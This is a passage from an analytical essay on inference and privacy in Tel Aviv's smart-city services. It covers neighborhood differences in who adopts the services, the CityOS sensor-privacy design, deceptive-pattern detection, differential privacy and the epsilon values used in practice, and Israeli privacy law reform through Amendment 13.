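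Even this minimum hints at a family's religious practice once the child is enrolled. Israel has separate secular and religious public schools, so the choice of school is a strong clue. The education department cannot assign a place without knowing the school, so minimal collection does not prevent the inference. The protection has to come from rules about who may use the record and for what.

Several of the guide's recommendations do this, including restricting access within the city government, logging who reads which data, and publishing an annual report on the city's databases and information sharing. The annual report would help residents discover that a school record had reached another agency, but it would be less useful for discovering that someone in the department that already held the record had drawn a new conclusion from it. The guide's privacy assessment covers which data a system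 needs, and it could usefully also cover which sensitive facts someone could derive from the data.

### Who appears in the data

Toch's laboratory later examined who uses such services in "Place Matters: Neighborhood Effects on Smart City Service Adoption." Tel Aviv University's *New paper accepted to the Journal of Urban Technology* summarizes the paper's conclusion as "where people live matters, not just who they are." Donio and Toch's 2025 preprint appears to be an earlier version of the paper and gives more detail.

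Interviewers telephoned residents of four neighborhoods between November 2016 and January 2017 and obtained 489 usable responses, in Hebrew or Arabic. Bavli and the City Center are in the wealthier north of the city, and Shapira and Ajami are in the poorer south. The survey asked about people's use of technology, the value they saw in digital services and their use of municipal services such as Digi-Tel. It also asked whether it bothered them that the city photographed public areas or that someone collected their location. The model of adoption has the form

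A = σ₁U + σ₂T + σ₃P + error

in which A is adoption, U is the perceived usefulness of digital services, T is skill with technology and P is concern about privacy. Donio and Toch found that usefulness and skill went with more adoption and privacy concern with less. Northern residents scored higher on all three and adopted the services more. Their greater concern about privacy evidently did not outweigh the other two factors.

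The directions of these effects are more reliable than their sizes because some of the preprint's statistics conflict. For instance, it describes one City Center result as both significant and not significant. The main evidence that place matters beyond personal characteristics is also indirect. A neighborhood model fitted the data better than a separate demographic model, but a single model containing both would have tested the claim more directly. *The urban digital lifestyle*, by Hatuka, Zur and Mendoza, offers some support, since it also finds that lifestyle and place of residence explain people's digital activities better than social background does.

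Donio and Toch focus on unequal access to services and recommend digital training in some neighborhoods and more openness about data in others. Their results also suggest that if northern residents use Digi-Tel more, its records describe their lives better, though Donio and Toch do not draw this inference. A planner who relied on those records to decide which events or repairs people want would give too little weight to residents of Shapira and Ajami. Language may have made this worse, because Digi-Tel's interface was in Hebrew in 2016 and many people in Ajami speak Arabic.

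Residents who don't join Digi-Tel can still appear in the city's other data. Cameras record both members and non-members, and welfare files probably cover poorer areas more fully than richer ones. A resident of Shapira could therefore be missing from the data the city uses to offer discounts and reminders, but still appear in the data it uses for inspections. The city could also train a model on Digi-Tel members and apply it to neighbors who haven't joined, for whom it would probably be less accurate.

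### CityOS

The 2018 guide relies mainly on officials to follow rules. In *CityOS*, Cavicchioli, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose software that would enforce some of the limits itself. Toch was not involved in the project, which comes from Columbia and Rutgers. Its designers also think notice and consent is poorly suited to public sensing.

CityOS runs on a computer beside the sensors, for example at an intersection, and controls what other programs can do with the video. The limits it sets depend on how far the data reaches in time and space.

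- **Momentary sensing.** A program that warns pedestrians of an approaching car can analyze live video, but CityOS erases the program's memory after a period of seconds to a few minutes. The program can send its warnings only to devices nearby.
- **Accumulation at one place.** A program that counts cyclists at the intersection over hours or days receives no stored video. CityOS releases only totals, to which it adds random noise under differential privacy.
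- **Linking across places.** To measure movement between neighborhoods, people's own phones record the trip and send encrypted reports, which the system combines into statistics. Each phone has a privacy budget, and stops reporting when the budget runs out.

Tel Aviv's parking experiment would fit the first level. The software could look for empty spaces in the live video and broadcast a list of them to nearby drivers, without sending the video to the startup.

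The protection makes counts over short periods much less accurate. Using bicycle counts from a New York bridge, Cavicchioli and colleagues found a typical error of 277% for hourly totals but only 8% for 12-hour totals, so a planner could compare days but not rush hours. These figures assume that the tracking software never mistakes one person for more than nine different people. That limit was the worst case observed in a benchmark of 191 people, so the guarantee could fail in a more crowded scene.

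For the third level, they used records of 29.2 million trips on the Hangzhou metro. Each report used 0.5 units of a rider's weekly budget, so a budget of 5 covered ten trips, enough for 93% of riders. With that budget, the error in weekly route statistics was about 8%. With a budget of 1, which covered only two trips, the error rose to 81%. These figures assume every rider's phone takes part. In a real city, the statistics would leave out people without the app, and Tel Aviv's experience suggests that those people would be spread unevenly across neighborhoods.

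CityOS would make it much harder for a company to build a record of one person's movements and infer a routine or an illness from it. It offers less protection against the authorities, because Cavicchioli and colleagues exclude broad government surveillance from the threats they try to stop, including surveillance by officials who can demand access to many sites. The police in Tel Aviv already had such access in 2016. If the city adopted CityOS but kept a separate video link for the police, the software's limits would not apply to that link.

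## Design and legal responses, and how far they reach

Protections against inference can stop an organization from collecting data, stop it from drawing conclusions, or restrict how it uses those conclusions. Toch's practical work has mostly dealt with collection, as when he and Hatuka advised Israeli cities on collecting minimal data. His research on differential privacy deals with what an observer can learn from data already collected.

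### Nudges and deceptive interfaces

A nudge steers people toward one option, without removing the others, by changing how the choice appears. Toch led a project called "Guiding and Incentivizing Cyber-Security Behavior," which tried to nudge users toward safer and more private decisions. He told The Jerusalem Post that games with points, rewards and gentle reminders seemed to work best. He also said that changing the default option can significantly alter what people choose. The article gives no figures for these effects.

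Defaults are probably the most useful of these tools against inference, because they also protect people who never think about it. If a phone comes with location sharing off, app companies get no movement history to analyze from owners who leave the settings alone. Reminders and games depend more on the user's judgment. Wang and colleagues found that people are poor at anticipating what a model can infer, so a reminder to share carefully might stop someone from posting a diagnosis but not from giving an app access to a calendar full of clinic appointments. Toch also said that younger and more affluent people were more likely to be skilled at protecting their privacy. Tools that rely on skill may therefore be least useful to the people who need help most.

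Companies that want more data can use the same techniques. Toch's Interacting with Technology Lab (IWiT Lab) studies deceptive patterns, also known as dark patterns. The lab's *Deceptive Patterns* describes them as manipulative interface tricks that push people into buying more, signing up or doing other things that mainly benefit the app. A familiar example is a cookie banner with a bright "accept" button and a refusal option hidden two screens away. In July 2025, IWiT Lab (2025) announced a grant from the Israel Science Foundation to develop robust methods for identifying such patterns. The announcement reports no results.

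Other researchers already have working detectors. *Automatically Detecting Online Deceptive Patterns* (Nayak, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes software that finds the buttons and text in a screenshot of a web page and uses a language model to judge whether they are deceptive. Regulators may need more than that, because a manipulative button is not necessarily illegal. Rossi and Parkin (2026) interviewed nine practitioners who work in or alongside regulatory bodies, and the title of their paper, *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*, suggests this difficulty.

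A good detector could help someone refuse a request for data they would otherwise have accepted by mistake. It could do nothing about the retailer that infers a pregnancy from purchases, because that inference never appears on a screen. When a company acts on an inference through the interface, for instance by showing a countdown offer to a shopper whom a model predicts will give in, the detector might flag the countdown but not the prediction behind it. Nudges and pattern detection limit data collection, but they don't restrict what a company infers from data it already has.

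### Differential privacy and epsilon

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of a firm's employees plan to resign. Each employee tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully. If it lands tails, she tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. An employee who plans to resign will say "yes" three times in four, and one who plans to stay will say it one time in four, so a single "yes" is only weak evidence that she plans to resign. But if p is the true share who plan to resign, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2, so a researcher who counts 30% can estimate that 10% plan to resign.

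This method, randomized response, is one of the simplest forms of differential privacy. The parameter epsilon (ε) limits how much an output can reveal about one person. Here a "yes" is three times as likely from a leaver as from a stayer, and epsilon is the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 1.1.

Khavkin and Toch (2025), in *Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World*, give the general definition. A randomized computation M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in at most one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

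Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The term δ is a very small allowance for failure. If δ is zero, Bayes' rule implies that seeing the output can multiply an observer's odds by at most e^ε. Suppose an observer thinks it 50% likely that the computation used a certain person's data, which is odds of 1:1. With an epsilon of 1, the odds can rise to at most 2.72:1, or about 73%, and with an epsilon of 8, to at most 2,981:1, or over 99.9%. A real observer may learn much less than these limits allow, but at an epsilon of 8 the guarantee by itself rules out almost nothing.

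A lower epsilon requires more noise. An analyst publishing a count of people, for example, can add a random number whose typical size is 1/ε, which shifts the count by about one person when epsilon is 1 and about ten when it is 0.1.

The protection also depends on who adds the noise. In the central form of differential privacy, people send their real data to an organization, which adds noise to the results it releases. In the local form, each person's device adds noise before sending anything, as the employees did with their coins. Only the local form protects people from the organization itself, because in the central form the organization can analyze the raw records however it likes.

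### The settings organizations choose

Khavkin and Toch reviewed 140 sources to find out which values of epsilon people receive in practice. Of these, 81 were academic studies of applications and 42 described deployments by companies, governments and non-profits. The table combines some of the review's figures with the ceilings that follow from each epsilon when δ is zero.

| Epsilon | Where it occurs | Highest possible certainty, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
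|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Median in academic research | 52.5% | 10.9% |
| 2.7 | Median in commercial deployments | 93.7% | 62.3% |
| 5.8 | Median in government and non-profit deployments | 99.7% | 97.3% |
| 8 | Apple's statistics on videos that play automatically in Safari | 99.97% | 99.7% |

The computer scientist Damien Desfontaines makes the same point in *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?* With a privacy budget (epsilon) of 7, an attacker who is 10% sure of a guess can become more than 99% sure.

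The medians are only roughly comparable, because the epsilons cover different units of data. Apple's epsilon of 8 covers a single event, and a device can send two such events a day. Other figures cover a person's data for a day, a month or an entire release. LinkedIn's tool for measuring audience engagement has an epsilon of 0.15 for one query but 34.9 for all the queries one analyst may make in a month, so the first number alone gives a very misleading idea of the protection. Local deployments also tended to have significantly higher epsilons than central ones, partly because each device has to add its own noise.

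Protection can vary even within one product. Google's phone keyboard predicts the next word with an epsilon of about 1 for Brazilian Portuguese, 4.8 for American English and 6.8 for German. Microsoft's researchers used 3 as their main setting when they tested a system that suggests email replies, and the company deployed it at 4, the highest value its internal policy allowed. Khavkin and Toch call this a 33% weakening, which is correct for epsilon itself, but the largest possible change in an observer's odds grew by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Google lowered epsilon for Trends from 6 in tests to 2 per query in the product, although the privacy loss adds up when one person contributes to many queries.

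Organizations often gave weak reasons for their choices. A quarter of the commercial deployments and 59% of the academic papers offered no justification. (IWiT Lab's *New accepted paper*, a summary for a wider audience, gives the commercial share as "most," but the paper's count is 8 of 32.) Some organizations relied on precedent. Israel's Ministry of Health cited earlier releases elsewhere when it aimed for a total epsilon below 10 for its synthetic birth records. If everyone does this, one generous setting can be used to justify the next. Khavkin and Toch also report that epsilon has been rising over time in both companies and government, and they found no deployment that considered users' privacy preferences.

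They conclude that choosing epsilon is a policy decision as well as a technical one, and they support an "Epsilon Registry," a public record of settings and the reasons for them. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the idea. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) is about a registry that its researchers plan to launch with the organizations OpenDP and Oblivious. A registry seems well worth having because it would expose weak guarantees to regulators and journalists, but it would not set a maximum epsilon.

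Privacy protection may also make a model harder to explain. Toch, Khavkin and others examine this problem in *Pushing the (Decision) Boundaries* (2026). IWiT Lab introduces the paper by noting that people often ask how much accuracy a model loses to privacy protection, then asks what happens to its explanations. In a separate experiment on medical images, CERN's *The Interplay Between Explainability and Differential Privacy in Federated Healthcare* reports that standard methods for highlighting the parts of a scan that influenced a model often broke down under strong privacy settings. The noise added for privacy did much more damage at hospitals with unusual, varied data than at those with standardized data. This matters for inference because a person who wants to dispute a prediction needs a reliable explanation of how the model reached it.

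### People outside the dataset

Suppose 1,000 hospital patients with a certain pattern of purchases agree to share their supermarket records for research. Of these patients, 400 have diabetes, compared with 8% of the general population. The hospital publishes the diabetes count with an epsilon of 1. The noise typically changes the count by about one patient, so anyone can still use it to predict that a person with this pattern has about a 40% chance of having diabetes.

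Dana has never been a patient at the hospital and took no part in the research. An insurer obtains her purchase records, sees the pattern and raises its estimate that she has diabetes from 8% to 40%. The hospital has still kept its promise to every participant. If Dana had joined the study, the true figure would have been at most 401 in 1,001, or 40.06%, so her participation would have made almost no difference to the result. Differential privacy guarantees this, but it cannot protect her from an inference that doesn't depend on her participation. Lowering epsilon to 0.1 would typically move the count by ten patients, leaving the rate between about 39% and 41%.

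Many specialists would say this is how it should be. In their textbook on differential privacy, Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth discuss a smoker whose insurance costs rise after a study shows that smoking causes cancer. They accept that the study may have harmed him, but don't consider this a leak of his information, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without him. Their position has merit, since a guarantee against learning anything general about people would rule out most medical research. But it doesn't help Dana, who may want to keep her illness from the insurer even if nobody leaked it.

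Khavkin and Toch do not discuss this problem. Their definition of privacy loss includes uses of data that "affect others' experiences," but the dangers they list for Google's keyboard, such as a model memorizing someone's unusual phrases, all concern the people whose devices helped train the model. They also praise differential privacy because its guarantee does not depend on who the adversary is. The measure Toch proposed with Birman does depend on the adversary, and by that measure Dana has lost privacy to the insurer even though every epsilon stayed within its limit. The 2025 comparison does not reconcile the two ideas.

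Differential privacy limits what can be inferred about participants from the results an organization releases. Its local form also limits what the organization can collect. Protecting Dana would require some control over her purchase records or over how an insurer may use its estimate, and both are matters for law.

### Toch on legislation and the privacy council

In his interview with The Jerusalem Post, Toch encouraged the government to offer privacy courses in schools and to senior citizens. He thought people needed to understand how computer systems work and what will happen to their data. "Otherwise," he said, "they cannot make good decisions." This is sensible advice about data that people choose to share. It fits less well with the 2018 paper, because even a well-informed shopper cannot make a decision about an estimate that a retailer never shows her.

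Toch resigned from the Privacy Protection Council over institutional concerns. IWiT Lab (2023) announced the resignation in July 2023, during the Israeli government's attempt to reduce the powers of the courts. The newspaper Calcalist described it as a protest against a bill to abolish the "reasonableness" standard, which judges used to strike down government decisions they found extremely unreasonable. In a message reproduced by Tel Aviv University, Toch wrote that it was hard to give up the position of a gatekeeper at such a time, but that Justice Minister Yariv Levin was turning the council into a cover for the fading independence of privacy protection. Neither this message nor IWiT Lab's shorter statement, *Resigning from the Council for the Protection of Privacy*, mentions AI or inference.

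His other stated reason was the risk to the EU's recognition of Israel's data protection, which lets companies send personal data there without extra safeguards. The European Commission renewed that recognition in January 2024. In remarks republished by IWiT Lab, Toch told Calcalist that he was relieved, because losing it would have been a serious obstacle for Israeli companies with business in Europe, and that he was glad the judicial system had kept its independence. Toch did not connect his concern to inference, but it applies there too, because people rarely see the inferences organizations make about them. They therefore depend heavily on a regulator that is free to investigate, especially when the organization is part of the government.

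### The right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt's *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) is the best-known proposal for regulating inferences directly. They argued that European data protection law gives people considerable control over the data that goes into an analysis and much less over the conclusions drawn from it. In a 2014 case about applications for residence permits, for example, the EU's Court of Justice held that applicants' details were personal data but that an official's legal analysis of them was not. Wachter and Mittelstadt took this and later rulings to mean that data protection law does little to ensure that conclusions about people are sound.

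Their right would cover "high-risk" inferences, which threaten someone's privacy or reputation, or which are hard to verify but used for important decisions. Before using one, an organization would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference and why the inference is relevant to the decision. It would also have to show that its data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The person could later challenge the inference as unreasonable.

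The employer that estimates a 60% chance that an employee will resign would have to justify using her commuting records and phone calls to do so, and explain why a guess about her plans should affect her promotion. This would apply even if she had accepted the terms of her company phone. Because the duty falls on the employer first, she would not have to discover the estimate for the law to start protecting her. Of the responses considered here, this one aims most directly at inference, and it also limits use.

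Companies will object to a right to reasonable inferences on the grounds that a full explanation would reveal trade secrets, a conflict Wachter and Mittelstadt recognize. Requiring statistical reliability may also encourage an employer to collect more data to improve its model. A reliable inference can also be intrusive. Toch and Birman's measure would treat a more accurate forecast of an employee's resignation as a greater loss of privacy, so an accuracy test alone could approve the inferences that worried them. Most of the protection would have to come from judging some data an unacceptable basis for some conclusions, and regulators and courts would have to make those judgments case by case.

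### Israeli law since 2025

In April 2025, Israel's Privacy Protection Authority published draft guidance on how the country's privacy law applies to AI. Under the draft, the law covers personal information that a system infers about people as well as information they enter. The draft also requires organizations that rely on consent to tell people enough about the system's purposes and risks for them to understand what they are agreeing to. The authority had published a separate draft on consent two months earlier, which the Israel Democracy Institute (2025) welcomed as serious and thorough.

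Rules that cover inferred data improve on those that cover only inputs. Requiring informed consent is less promising, because people would still consent before most inferences exist. The authority issued the AI guidance as a draft for public comment, so its text could change, but drafts can still have some effect in Israel. In July 2025, the authority said it would apply the interpretation in another draft, on privacy officers, when enforcing the law, while taking into account that the document was not final, according to the law firm Meitar (2025).

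Amendment 13 to the Protection of Privacy Law, which took effect in August 2025, is binding. It made three main kinds of change.

- **Definitions.** Personal information now means data about any identified or identifiable person, and the law has a new list of especially sensitive types, including health and genetic data.
- **Administration.** Fewer organizations have to register their databases, but some have to notify the authority about large sensitive ones, as the Hebrew guide *תיקון מס' 13 לחוק הגנת הפרטיות* (2025) explains. Some also have to appoint a privacy officer.
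- **Enforcement.** The authority can impose fines of hundreds of thousands of shekels, and millions in extreme cases. Courts can award exemplary damages of up to 10,000 shekels per violation. An English translation of the amended law, *Protection of Privacy Law, 5741-1981*, also lists a power to order an organization to stop a violation.

The new definition should make it easier to argue that a recorded estimate of someone's health is personal, and even sensitive, information. But the purchases behind the estimate would usually remain ordinary data, so the law still sorts information by type. The amendment does more to strengthen enforcement than to limit analysis. It added no general right to challenge an automated decision, and no duty to justify an inference in advance, as Wachter and Mittelstadt propose. Its omissions are a subject of debate in Israel. *Reforming Privacy Law in Israel*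 (Aridor Hershkovitz, 2026) assesses both the reform and "What It Still Fails to Cover."

Some inferences may be easier to challenge under an older part of the law, which since 1981 has restricted the use of information about a person's private affairs for any purpose other than the one they gave it for. An Israeli employee could argue that she provided her commuting records so that the firm would pay her fares, and that forecasting her resignation is a different purpose. She also has a right to inspect the information a database holds about her, which would include the 60% estimate if the courts accept the authority's view of inferred data. But she would only think to ask for the estimate if she suspected it existed.
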